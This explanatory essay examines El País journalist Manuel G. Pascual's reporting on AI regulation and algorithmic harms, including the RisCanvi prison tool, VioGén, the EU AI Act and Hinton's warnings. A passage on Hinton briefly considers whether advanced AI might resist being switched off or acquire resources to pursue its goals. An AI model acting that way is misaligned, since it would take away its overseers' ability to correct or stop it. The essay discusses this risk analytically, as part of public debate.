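# Manuel G. Pascual's El País reporting on AI regulation and algorithmic harms

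## Who is Manuel G. Pascual, and how can a reporter's views be read?

Manuel G. Pascual (Manuel González Pascual) is a technology journalist at El País, one of Spain's most widely read newspapers. His subjects include the European Union's AI law, automated systems that harm people, the companies that build AI, and the dispute over how dangerous the technology could become. Much of this work consists of news reports and interviews that mostly present what other people say, so readers have to infer Pascual's own views on regulation and can easily get them wrong.

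In the spring of 2020, Pascual was *jefe de redacción*, roughly managing editor, of El País Retina, the newspaper's magazine on digital change. The mastheads of two issues, *La pandemia que nos obligó a ser virtuales* (2020) and *¿Qué aspecto tendrá la escuela que viene?* (2020), list him in that post under the director, Bernardo Marín García, and as one of eight members of the editorial committee. He also interviewed Srećko Horvat, a Croatian philosopher who fears that technology is leading to a new totalitarianism, for the May issue, and Cathy O'Neil, an American mathematician known for her criticism of algorithms, for the June issue.

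CILAC Forum's *All Posts By Manu González Pascual* lists four later texts under his name. The page belongs to a Latin American and Caribbean science forum linked to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The dates are the forum's and may be republication dates. The earliest text, from December 2022, is a science story about a program from DeepMind, Google's AI research company, that had learned to play the board game Stratego like an expert human. The two from March 2023 are an interview with the American writer Jonathan Crary, who wants limits on the internet for the planet's sake, and a news report on three experts who left the Spanish government's AI Advisory Council in protest against a scientific agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The last, from April 2023, is an interview with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official, who argued that technology should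 have to meet quality standards before it goes on sale, as medicines do.

Four of these six texts are interviews, and all four interviewees either criticise the technology industry or want rules for it. This may reflect the reporter's own views, but the sample is lopsided. A forum tied to UNESCO had an obvious reason to carry an interview with a UNESCO official, and it may have left out many of Pascual's articles on other subjects, such as new phones. The Stratego story also suggests that he doesn't look only for harm, since its summary presents the program as opening new paths for science.

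### The AI Act and AESIA

"Regulation" here mostly means the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission's *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the day the law came into force, calls it the first comprehensive AI law in the world. The law applies to public bodies and private companies, inside and outside the EU, whenever they put an AI system on the European market or its use affects people there. Both the maker of a program that screens job applicants and the bank that buys it can have duties. The law exempts research before a product reaches the market and systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

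The duties grow with the risk, and the risk depends on what a system is for.

| Level of risk | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; police predictions about an individual based only on profiling; indiscriminate collection of facial images to build databases | Prohibition |
| High | Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment; many police and border uses | Assessment before sale or use, and continuing duties |
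| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) | People must know that they face a machine or artificial content |
| Minimal | Most other systems | No additional duties |

Most of the law's detail concerns high-risk systems. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must show that it meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and must do so again if the system changes substantially. Public authorities that use one must register it in a public EU database. Police and migration systems go into a section that only supervisory authorities can consult, which matters to a journalist trying to find out how such a system works.

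A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, the large systems that companies build into many products. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

Spain's supervisory agency is AESIA, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial. According to the European Commission, the Act expects national authorities to audit high-risk systems, monitor them after they reach the market, and receive reports of serious incidents, and it lets them demand the information they need to investigate a breach.

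The law has many separate parts, so people whom a newspaper reader might describe as "for regulation" can hold different positions. Someone can support the ban on social scoring but think the rules for general-purpose models are excessive, or support the whole law but doubt that a national agency will enforce it. An article that documents a harmful algorithm is compatible with all of these positions.

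### From an article to an opinion

Pascual's interview with O'Neil, in the June 2020 issue of El País Retina, is a convenient test. O'Neil had worked in finance before she published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016, a book about opaque, harmful and widely used algorithms. Contact-tracing apps, which use Bluetooth to record who has been near whom and warn people of possible covid-19 infection, prompted the interview. Spain and the United States were both looking for a version that met Western standards of privacy.

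O'Neil expected the apps to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to software. Prisoners, many old people and the homeless have no smartphone. Migrants without papers would not use the app because they fear deportation, and neither would people who cannot afford to miss work. Others have a phone and papers but no insurance to pay for treatment. She said these groups coincide almost perfectly with the population at greatest risk of infection, so the app would miss the people who most needed it.

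This argument is O'Neil's, and publishing it does not mean that Pascual agrees with it. In the introduction, however, he writes in his own voice. He says that having an algorithm pick the best candidate for a job or decide on a loan "guarantees nothing", since the method is neither impartial nor technically perfect and does not prevent discrimination. He adds that this now seems obvious, although a few years earlier handing such decisions to software had looked like a good idea. He attributes none of this to O'Neil, so it is the article's best evidence of his own views. It shows fairly clearly that by 2020 he regarded the fallibility of automated decisions about people as settled.

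A few lines later, Pascual writes that algorithms are not sexist, racist or classist but that their developers' decisions can make the results so, and he concludes that the least well-off suffer most. This passage ends his summary of O'Neil's book, and in the next sentence he says that she expects the same from the apps. He may be giving his own opinion or paraphrasing hers, so the passage is weak evidence of his own views unless he says something similar elsewhere when he isn't summarising a book.

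The profile of Horvat in the May issue of El País Retina is a clearer example of how a reader could mistake a subject's views for Pascual's. In one sentence, Pascual paraphrases Horvat without quotation marks, writing that "we" must shed obsolete ideas such as borders, national identities and economic liberalism. Out of context, the sentence would make Pascual sound like a revolutionary. But he has just called Horvat a convinced anticapitalist, and he goes on to point out Horvat's "Marxist jargon".

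Questions are harder to interpret than statements. Several of the nine questions or remarks Pascual put to O'Neil challenge her. He asked whether the app would work if everyone had a smartphone and a connection, and remarked that she did not seem to trust people much. When she said that the West already had something like China's social credit system, he objected that in the United States private companies carry out the surveillance for commercial ends, while in China the government centralises it. O'Neil granted that Beijing controls the companies, but answered that Western governments let the surveillance happen and benefit from it. A good interviewer also presses people he agrees with, so these objections don't prove that Pascual disagreed with her, but they do suggest that he was not simply giving her a platform.

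Pascual did not ask O'Neil about law. She raised it herself, calling American privacy laws extremely poor, and his next question went back to the app and whether it would add to the web of surveillance. This means little, because the pandemic was the main subject at the time and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The interview is evidence of his view of algorithms, but inferring his view of regulation from that would be mostly guesswork.

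Headlines deserve even more caution. The headline of the O'Neil interview is a quotation, shortened from one of her answers, saying that Western governments, unlike China's, do not tell people they are being watched. In the same issue, the cover presents O'Neil as doubting that apps can control the pandemic, the table of contents lists the interview as "Against the apps", and the section's opening page calls her "the tamer of algorithms". Each gives a different idea of what the article is about. At most newspapers the reporter could deny responsibility for all four, since editors often write the headlines, but Pascual was one of the editors here and may have helped write them.

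His post also complicates what the choice of subjects and sources shows about his views. A *jefe de redacción* has more say than a staff reporter over whom the magazine interviews, so the choice of O'Neil and Horvat is somewhat more informative. Publishers also influence the choice. Horvat had a new book out and would have come to Spain to promote it if not for the pandemic, and the interview with Crary also deals with a new book. The magazine published differing views, too. Immediately before the O'Neil interview, the June issue has a friendly article by Patricia Coll Rubio about a laboratory that develops payment by facial recognition, whose director says that convenience outweighs distrust. Pascual's role in running the magazine is not a reason to read that article as his opinion, and the same applies to critical pieces that other people signed.

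A signed column or analysis is better evidence of a reporter's views than any of this, because writers are encouraged to give their own judgments in those forms. Without one, the next best evidence is a pattern across many articles over several years, in which the same kind of harm, the same kind of expert and the same assumption in the introductions recur at times that a publisher's schedule doesn't explain.

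### The newspaper's part in it

Readers have to check who wrote an article before attributing any such pattern to Pascual, since he is not the only person who covers these subjects for El País. Fundació Bofill's *Pablo Jiménez Arandia* describes a journalist who specialises in the social and political effects of technology, has investigated the use of AI in the public sector with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and contributes to the same newspaper. Someone who remembers an El País article about an algorithm but not its author could be thinking of either journalist's work.

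A newspaper can also shape a story published under a reporter's name. In *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) studied how Spanish newspapers reworked a New York Times article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and treated the changes as a sign of each paper's editorial interests. If a newspaper's interests can affect framing in this way, an alarming tone in one of Pascual's articles may come partly from El País.

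Andrés Ortega Garrido, of the University of Bergamo, tried to measure the tone of El País itself in a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación*, a collection by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury (2024). He gathered what he describes as practically all the newspaper's texts on ChatGPT from the chatbot's first year, November 2022 to November 2023: thirty news items, six opinion articles, three interviews and an editorial, totalling 40,373 words. He used a program to find words and phrases that were unusually frequent in these texts compared with a very large collection of general Spanish from the web. He then read each one in context and classified it as positive, negative or neutral.

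The terms on the list are more negative than positive. They include "deepfakes", "cybersecurity", "disinformation", "bias" and "apocalyptic", along with phrases about threats to humanity and job losses. Ortega Garrido concludes that the newspaper gave the most space to problems, risks and threats, especially to security and then to employment, though it also weighed the advantages. Comparing genres, he found no very revealing difference between news and opinion. This suggests that a journalist's judgments may appear in news stories as well as opinion pieces, though six opinion articles are weak evidence.

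The general finding also rests on small numbers. "Risk of artificial intelligence" occurs three times in the whole collection, as often as "advantage of artificial intelligence", and "existential threat" occurs twice, possibly in a single article. The negative tilt therefore depends a good deal on how Ortega Garrido classified the words. He did not compare El País with another newspaper, though he proposes this for later work, so the chapter does not show whether El País was gloomier than its rivals. The chapter quotes five of the newspaper's contributors by name, all from articles published between 21 and 25 November 2023. Pascual is not among them, and because the chapter does not list the forty texts, it is unknown whether the sample includes any of his articles.

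## What has he reported about algorithms that harm people?

The clearest example of Pascual's own reporting on such a system is his long El País article *RisCanvi* (11 July 2021), about the tool of the same name that Catalan prisons use to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending. The article explains how the program works and gives its defenders and critics roughly equal room. The program was twelve years old by then, and Pascual remarks that few people knew a machine made such a sensitive assessment.

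Other El País stories about AI harms could be mistaken for his. Paula Medina alone wrote *The Venezuelan ghost workers who are feeding artificial intelligence* (2023), which reports on migrants who label data for tiny sums. Derechos Digitales' *The iris business in Latin America* (2026) describes an El País article on Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises, but does not name the reporter.

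### How RisCanvi works

Prisoners in Spain need a judge's approval for parole or the open regime known as *tercer grado*. The judge receives a report from a team of prison professionals, and in Catalonia an algorithm produces part of it.

Staff begin with a short version of ten items, including the prisoner's history of violence, age at first offence, problems with drugs or alcohol, and family support. The result is either low or high risk. If it is high, staff move to the full version, which has 43 items and requires a structured interview. Its items include education, IQ, personality disorders, impulsiveness, the criminal history of the people around the prisoner, and the distance from home to the prison. The program weights the answers and rates the risk as low, medium or high. It makes five separate predictions: reoffending in general, violent reoffending, violence inside prison, self-harm,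 and breaking the conditions of leave. Staff are supposed to update the assessment every six months.

The weights also vary with the prisoner's sex, age and nationality. Pascual mentions this in half a sentence and quotes nobody on it. It deserved more attention, because two prisoners who give identical answers could get different results if they have different nationalities.

The tool was created partly to let people out of prison. Jordi Camps, head of rehabilitation services for the Catalan prison administration, told Pascual that officials wanted better forecasts above all for low-risk inmates, some of whom were getting no leave. In 2007 Camps's team approached a University of Barcelona research group led by the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo. The group studied risk factors for two years, drew the 43 items from a database of 800 cases, and had the tool ready in 2009.

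### What the sources told him

Pascual quotes six people. Camps and the psychologist Marian Martínez work for the prison service, and Pueyo directed the group that built the tool. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University, had studied the tool independently with access to the algorithm. The other two are critics: Gemma Galdón, head of the auditing firm Eticas, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms. He quotes no prisoner, defence lawyer or judge. A judge would have been particularly useful, since one of the critics' main complaints is that nobody has made clear how much the score should count in the judge's decision.

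Camps defends the tool by arguing that people are biased too. Rapists often behave very well in prison, which can mislead the official who assesses them, and another official may judge Roma prisoners or drug users more harshly. Camps says a common list of factors softens such prejudices. Martínez adds that a high score does not necessarily keep someone inside, because the prison can shorten a leave or require an electronic tag instead. Pueyo's argument, which Pascual prints without comment, is weaker. He says that twelve years of use without a crisis show that the tool works, but a tool that few outsiders have examined could go wrong for a long time without causing a crisis.

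The critics worry most about how staff use the program. Staff can change a rating they think is wrong, and Camps says they do so in only 1% of cases. Galdón calls this discretion an extremely serious problem because, without clear instructions, some users will approve whatever the software produces. Jaume-Palasí fears that officials will hide behind the algorithm when it suits them and reject it when it contradicts their prejudices. The 1% figure fits Galdón's worry better than Jaume-Palasí's, although staff would also make few changes if the ratings were nearly always reasonable.

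Pascual himself judges the tool in the first paragraph, writing that its effectiveness, on the available data, is "not bad". A year earlier, introducing his interview with Cathy O'Neil, he had written that leaving decisions about people to an algorithm guarantees nothing. The two statements are compatible, but the later one shows that he could distrust automated decisions in general and still judge a particular system fairly kindly.

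### Do the figures support "not bad"?

Castillo puts RisCanvi's AUC at 0.7. This means that, given a random prisoner who reoffended and a random one who did not, the tool has a 70% chance of scoring the first higher, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Castillo found that people given the same 43 items did about as well as the program, so he thinks its main strength is the choice of items rather than the calculation. He had found no evidence of major discrimination so far, but wanted much closer scrutiny because criminal justice data are among the most biased there are.

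The article's other figures come from a 2014 study by the Catalan government's centre for legal studies, which followed prisoners for four years after release. Pascual calls its conclusions *contundentes*, roughly "emphatic". He reports that 77% of the inmates rated medium or high risk reoffended, and 57% of those who did not reoffend had been rated low.

The second figure is less favorable than it sounds, because if 57% of the people who stayed out of trouble had a low rating, the other 43% had a medium or high one. A tool like this can harm those people, for instance through a shorter leave or a refusal, and the article does not discuss them.

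The 77% figure may be a slip. If half of 100 prisoners reoffend and the tool flags all 50 of them, it also flags 43% of the other 50, or about 21, so at most 70% of the flagged prisoners reoffend. To reach 77%, at least 59 of the 100 would have to reoffend, which is a high rate. The study may instead have found that 77% of the reoffenders had been rated medium or high, which is the figure usually reported alongside one like the 57%. In that case, if 30 in 100 reoffended, the tool would flag 23 of them and 30 of the other 70, so most of the people it flagged would not reoffend. Pascual's article alone doesn't settle which version is right, so it isn't safe to conclude from it that a prisoner with a medium or high score has a three in four chance of reoffending.

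### RisCanvi after 2021

Galdón told Pascual that Eticas would audit RisCanvi from outside in the third quarter of 2021, partly by talking to the people it affected. Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews that the audit, which included interviews with inmates, had found "substantial deficiencies" in the reliability of the tool's decisions. This is a harsher judgment than Castillo's or Pascual's. Eticas sells audits of algorithms, so it has a commercial interest in demand for them, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

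A second audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), appeared in the Catalan justice department's repository. It analysed all five of the tool's predictions and proposed improvements to the algorithm and its transparency. The critics in Pascual's article had asked for annual audits, so the two in 2024 only partly met their demand.

Later research also casts doubt on the routine that Pascual described, in which staff assess every new inmate and renew the assessment every six months. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet made one or the six months had run out. The study suggests that prisoners often lacked a valid assessment in practice, a possibility that none of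 Pascual's six sources raised, but it does not establish that the missing assessments led to the violence. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

### VioGén and the meaning of a low score

VioGén, the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for tracking gender-violence cases, raises the same two problems, human discretion and misleading percentages, with lives at stake. Pascual's RisCanvi article does not mention VioGén, and the account below comes from other people's work.

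When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a questionnaire. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes its 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon or had shown controlling behaviour. The program turns the answers into a risk level, which helps the police decide how much protection to give. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that one algorithm assesses the risk at first and another reassesses it periodically, and that judges can use the result when considering a protection order or pre-trial detention. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

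This rule is stricter than the one for RisCanvi, and it favors protecting the woman. An officer who does not believe her cannot lower the score. But if the score is too low, her safety depends on an officer who is willing to raise it. Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022, and the program rated her as low risk. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband, whom they had held overnight, killed her seven weeks later. ABC's *Spain Uses an Algorithm to Rank Women's Safety, but It Sometimes Fails* (2025) still described a debate over whether the system relies on the algorithm with too little human input.

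Eticas began looking into VioGén in 2017. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, it says that from 2018 it repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside. It ended up doing one from the outside, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which it dedicated to O'Neil. External auditors can examine the questionnaire and ask people how the police used it. Measuring how often the scores are right is much harder, because that takes the ministry's records of what happened to women at every risk level.

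The figures that became public in 2024 don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, summarising the New York Times investigation, records that 247 women had been killed since 2007 after an assessment by VioGén, and that 55 of the victims in a review of 98 homicides had scores of negligible or low risk. This means that 56% of the killed women in the review had low scores. It isn't the error rate for low scores, which would be the share of women with a low score who were later attacked or killed.

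In an invented example, the police assess 100,000 women and rate 80,000 of them as negligible or low risk. Of those 80,000 women, 55 are killed, or about 7 in 10,000. Of the remaining 20,000, 43 are killed, or about 21 in 10,000. Most of the victims had low scores, but women with higher scores were about three times as likely to be killed, so the program would have distinguished between the two groups to some extent.

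Protection also distorts the figures. Women with high scores get more protection, and those whose lives it saves never enter the homicide count, so the women who die will tend to be those the system rated low. Martinez and colleagues describe the main score as an estimate of the risk of any new act of gender violence, of any severity, so it was not designed to predict killings. The ministry added a separate scale for very serious or lethal violence only in 2019.

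The 55 deaths are still good evidence that a low VioGén score is a poor reason to send a woman home without protection, and they justify checking what the questionnaire missed in each case. The ministry's defence also has limits. It says that the women killed were about 0.03% of the 814,000 reported victims, and that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to roughly 15%. The first figure is tiny mainly because killings are rare, and the second could partly reflect other changes in policing and law. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness.

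### Does it matter whether these tools are AI?

Some specialists object to classifying VioGén as AI. Martinez and colleagues describe its algorithms as actuarial tools, built with classical statistics on a closed list of risk factors. Pascual likewise states that RisCanvi does not use artificial intelligence, and quotes Pueyo's description of "basic techniques of multiple regression", a standard statistical method for weighting several factors at once.

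Later in the article, however, he writes that the draft European AI regulation would classify a system like RisCanvi as high-risk, but he doesn't explain how a tool that isn't AI could fall under an AI law. Whether it could depends on how the law defines AI. *Desafíos ético-jurídicos en el uso de Inteligencia Artificial para el tratamiento masivo* (Cuadrado Gamarra, 2024) quotes the final text, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a fixed statistical formula "infers" anything in this sense.

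The label makes little difference to the prisoner or the woman at the police station, because a wrong score does the same damage whatever method produced it, but it matters more for transparency. A formula with a few dozen weights is simple enough to publish, and outsiders could recalculate it, so an authority that keeps it secret cannot claim that the system is too complex to explain.

Spanish courts have since ruled on a dispute about such secrecy, which concerned BOSCO, a program that helps decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In the examples in AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, the discount is worth up to 137 euros a year to the poorest applicants. Over half a million people had been refused it, some because of the software. Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, noticed errors in the program's results and requested the source code under Spain's transparency law. According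 to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022), the government refused, the national transparency council cited intellectual property, and a judge added that publishing the code would endanger public security and national defence.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, weighed the competing interests and reversed the outcome, ruling that Civio should have the code. The decision helps anyone who wants to examine an automated public decision in Spain, but it does not automatically open VioGén or RisCanvi to scrutiny, because the authorities could more plausibly cite security in those cases.

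## How has he covered AI law, the AI companies and the dispute over extreme risk?

Pascual began writing about the AI Act soon after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. In his RisCanvi article that July, he reported that the draft would classify such a tool as high-risk. In the spring of 2023, as the argument about extreme risk grew quickly, his byline appeared on a report about three experts who had resigned from the Spanish government's AI Advisory Council and on an interview with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO. The other El País pieces discussed below are translations, reprints and summaries that credit only the newspaper or name other reporters, so they show what El País told its readers but are not evidence of Pascual's views.

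### The AI Act from proposal to amendment

The Commission organised its 2021 draft around the uses of AI. This suited a single-purpose tool like RisCanvi but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, because the same model could write a poem, screen job applicants or produce propaganda. Lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate the model itself or only its uses. *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial»*, a Spanish legal study of the draft, has a separate chapter on "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models, as well as chapters on banned and high-risk systems.

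Satariano (2023) reported in *European Parliament takes step forward regulating AI by passing the AI Act* that the Parliament voted in June 2023 for a version of the act with rules on generative AI and a ban on facial recognition. Spain already had an example of what worried the ban's supporters. Manau's *Algorismes responsables?*, a classroom dossier for a Barcelona cultural centre, reprints a 2021 La Vanguardia article about the cameras at Madrid's Méndez Álvaro bus station. Since 2016 the cameras had compared every visitor's face with a police database of suspects. About 20 million travellers passed through the station each year, and very few knew their faces were being checked.

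Many governments wanted to keep facial recognition available to the police. The final law bans police from using it live in public places, except in listed cases such as the search for a missing person or the prevention of a terrorist attack. The main resistance to regulating general-purpose models came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly because they feared for their own young AI companies.

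Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023. Two of Pascual's colleagues, Ayuso and Fernández de Lis (2023), covered it for El País. They quoted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who called it a "historic moment", but they also raised doubts about how the law would work in practice and whether it would be strict enough to control the companies. The three governments had worried that it would be too strict.

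The Parliament approved the law in March 2024. CASADOMO (2024), a Spanish trade site, highlighted the ban on using surveillance-camera recordings to build facial recognition databases. That ban covers how a database is built, so by itself it would not stop cameras like those at Méndez Álvaro, which compared faces with a list the police already had. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024, as Cotino Hueso notes, and it came into force that August.

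The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the rules for new general-purpose models from August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them by up to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Industry had asked for more time. Digital-rights groups called the wider package of changes a rollback of people's protections.

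As adopted in 2024, the law gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, or less time if they changed a system's design significantly. So even if RisCanvi, the tool in Pascual's 2021 article, counts as AI, the duties he mentioned might not apply to it until nine years after he wrote about them.

### Spain's agency and its AI bill

The Spanish government approved the statute of AESIA, the agency that would enforce the European AI Act in Spain, in August 2023, a year before the Act came into force.

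On 11 March 2025 the Spanish cabinet took up a draft law on the good use and governance of AI. Suarez Puga (2026) writes in *¿Regular para innovar?* that it looks like the AI Act copied into a national law. The complaint is reasonable, because an EU regulation applies directly in Spain and repeating its text adds nothing. But the AI Act leaves some matters to each country, including the detailed rules on penalties and the choice of supervisory authorities. AESIA needs the penalty rules to punish anyone, so the bill could be useful even if most of it is repetition.

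Pascual's March 2023 report on the Advisory Council concerned a government choosing research partners, such as the United Arab Emirates, that its own advisers find unacceptable. Neither AESIA nor the bill would obviously solve this problem. The AI Act exempts research that has not reached the market, so a government can choose such partners and still comply fully with the Act.

### Hinton's argument about control

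Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left his post as a Google vice-president in May 2023 and spoke to El País by video call soon afterwards. *Global control of AI needed* (Journal of Daily Pages, 2023) and *Hinton issues another AI warning* (Mammoth Times) carry the same news report on the interview. The report credits El País but doesn't name the interviewer. Pascual may have conducted the interview, but the opinions in it are Hinton's.

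Hinton argued that, on present knowledge, the human brain probably learns less efficiently than a computer does. He added that a model like the one behind ChatGPT can process thousands of times more data than any person. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five to twenty years.

Hinton then turned to goals. *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção* (2023), El País' Portuguese translation of a later report, quotes this passage at length. He said that evolution gave people built-in goals. They feel pain so that they avoid injury, hunger so that they eat, and sexual desire so that they reproduce. AI systems did not evolve, so they do not necessarily have innate goals, and Hinton asked whether people can make sure the systems' goals are good for humans. Humans have built machines stronger than themselves and stayed in charge, but they have no experience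 with machines that are smarter. He concluded that people must learn to control AI while they develop it, because it will be too late once AI has outsmarted them.

The first step is less secure than it sounds, because a machine can see more data without learning efficiently from it. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. But a machine that learns inefficiently could still become more capable than a person, so the conclusion does not depend on efficient learning.

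A different objection to the step about goals is that a machine with no hunger or fear of death might have no reason to resist being switched off. People who worry about extreme risk usually answer that it doesn't need these instincts, because staying switched on and gaining resources will often help it achieve whatever goal it has. This answer is plausible for systems that act on their own over long periods, but less so for a program that only replies to questions.

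Hinton did not want to abandon AI. He praised its contribution to medicine, new materials and the forecasting of floods and earthquakes. He also listed more ordinary dangers, such as job losses and fake news. He mainly demanded that developers put as much effort into safety as into making AI more capable, which he said they were not doing.

### Why he thought a pause was naive

In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers, intellectuals and business people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They warned of lost jobs and disinformation, and said laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter had over 27,000 signatures by the time MIT Sloan reported on a talk Hinton gave that May.

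Hinton told El País that the proposed pause was "completely naive". At the event covered by MIT Sloan, he said that stopping might be rational but was unlikely, partly because companies and countries compete. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he gave the example of China, which he did not expect to stop. So he objected to the pause because he thought it would not happen, though he may well have thought it desirable.

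Two laboratories can end up racing even if both would prefer a joint pause, because each fears being the only one to stop and neither can easily check what the other is training. The letter's signatories partly addressed this by calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. That could work within a country, but rival countries would face the same problem unless they signed a treaty and found a way to verify compliance.

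Hinton's proposal that companies spend half their effort on safety has a similar weakness, because a company that does so will fall behind one that doesn't. He recognized this and said he did not know how to achieve such a balance in a capitalist system. A law is one way around this problem, because it binds competitors equally, at least where it applies. Hinton did want governments to require labels on fake images, and the AI Act has such a rule, but labels do little about the danger that frightened him most.

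Other Spanish coverage gave more space to people who rejected the alarm. Terrasa's (2023) El Mundo article, *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, began with a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a superior intelligence could be the last event in human history. It also presented scientists who dismissed such "catastrophism", and its headline quoted the view that halting development was not the solution. Like Hinton, these scientists rejected the pause, but their reason was that the fear was exaggerated, whereas he thought a pause was unworkable.

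### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 about 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a much shorter statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's signature was consistent with his rejection of the pause, because the statement proposed no specific action. For the same reason, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and keep building their systems.

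The El País report on the statement, which carries no reporter's name in its Portuguese version, is more alarming than its evidence justifies. It begins by calling the risk of extinction one of the signatories' "conclusions", but the statement, 22 words long in the original English, contains no argument. The report adds that Hinton believed AI could end civilisation within years, but the closest quotation it gives is his estimate of when AI will surpass human intelligence. It quotes nobody who doubted the danger. The signatories are senior enough for the statement to be taken seriously, but readers cannot infer from their seniority how likely extinction is.

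### Researchers who put present harms first

The critics Pascual is known to have interviewed discuss harm that existing tools have already caused or could cause. Cathy O'Neil spoke to him about contact-tracing apps, and Gemma Galdón and Lorena Jaume-Palasí about RisCanvi. Those interviews date from 2020 and 2021, so they cannot be replies to Hinton or the open letters, but they show the kinds of harm that could be neglected in a debate about distant risks.

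A case in La Vanguardia's 2021 article shows why some people find that prospect objectionable. In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported her husband's threats to the police. VioGén rated the case as mild, and a judge relied on that rating when refusing her a restraining order. Seven months later the husband murdered their two daughters, aged six and two. One can see that this system required attention without estimating when machines will surpass human intelligence.

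People who would put such harms first usually argue that politicians and journalists have limited time, the victims are identifiable, and the remedies are known. People concerned about extreme risk can answer that a danger is no smaller because another is more urgent, and that a method of control may take years to develop. Both points are sound. The main disagreement is about how probable the extreme outcome is and whether work on one problem greatly reduces work on the other. The El País pieces contain little evidence on either question.

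Both sides also start from the premise that engineers cannot fully predict how algorithms that learn from data will behave. Manau's dossier, which includes an interview with Hinton as well as the texts on discrimination, adapts an article by José Antonio Estévez on the difference between these algorithms and those that follow written rules. If a rule-based program treats women worse than men, a programmer can find and change the instruction responsible, although that may take some work. With a neural network, engineers can detect the bias in the results but cannot predict exactly what an adjustment will do. Estévez quotes the political geographer Louise Amoore on a computer scientist who told her that they could alter the weights in one layer and know that the output would change, but not how.

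This is close to the open letter's complaint that developers cannot understand or predict their systems. Estévez draws the more immediate conclusion that someone refused by an algorithm often gets no reasons and no appeal, whereas a judge has to give reasons and the person affected can appeal. Estévez adds that even the source code of a learning system does not reveal enough about how it reached its answer. The court victory over BOSCO's code would therefore help less if a future program learned its criteria from data.

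In her interview with Pascual, Gabriela Ramos proposed that technology, like medicines, should have to meet quality standards before it is sold. This could appeal to both sides, because companies would have to show that their products were safe before selling them but would not all have to stop work on the same day. Such a test would work well for a program that screens job applicants, because the examiners would know what to measure. It would work less well for the problem Hinton raises, because a system could be dangerous during development and there is no agreed test yet for whether a machine smarter than its examiners is safe.

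### OpenAI, Sam Altman and the power of the companies

Two weeks before the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his greatest fear was that the technology would go wrong. According to El País, he acknowledged that regulating generative AI was important and asked for cooperation to manage its disadvantages so that everyone could enjoy its enormous advantages. El País presented his testimony as further evidence of concern and did not examine what OpenAI might gain or lose from particular rules.

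An executive who warns of extinction and keeps building AI could have at least two motives. He may believe that others would build it less carefully if he stopped, which is Hinton's point about competition. Or he may think the warning is good for business, because it makes the product sound powerful and gives the company a say in the rules. He could have both motives, and signing a statement doesn't show which matters more, since it takes almost no effort. It would be more telling if a company supported a rule that delayed its own products. Elon Musk's motives are also unclear. He had helped found OpenAI, and he signed the March letter asking for a pause but launched a rival AI company, xAI, that same year.

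OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. The El País articles that Ortega Garrido quotes and attributes to named writers all date from the end of that crisis, so the fact that none are by Pascual is almost no evidence of how he covered the company.

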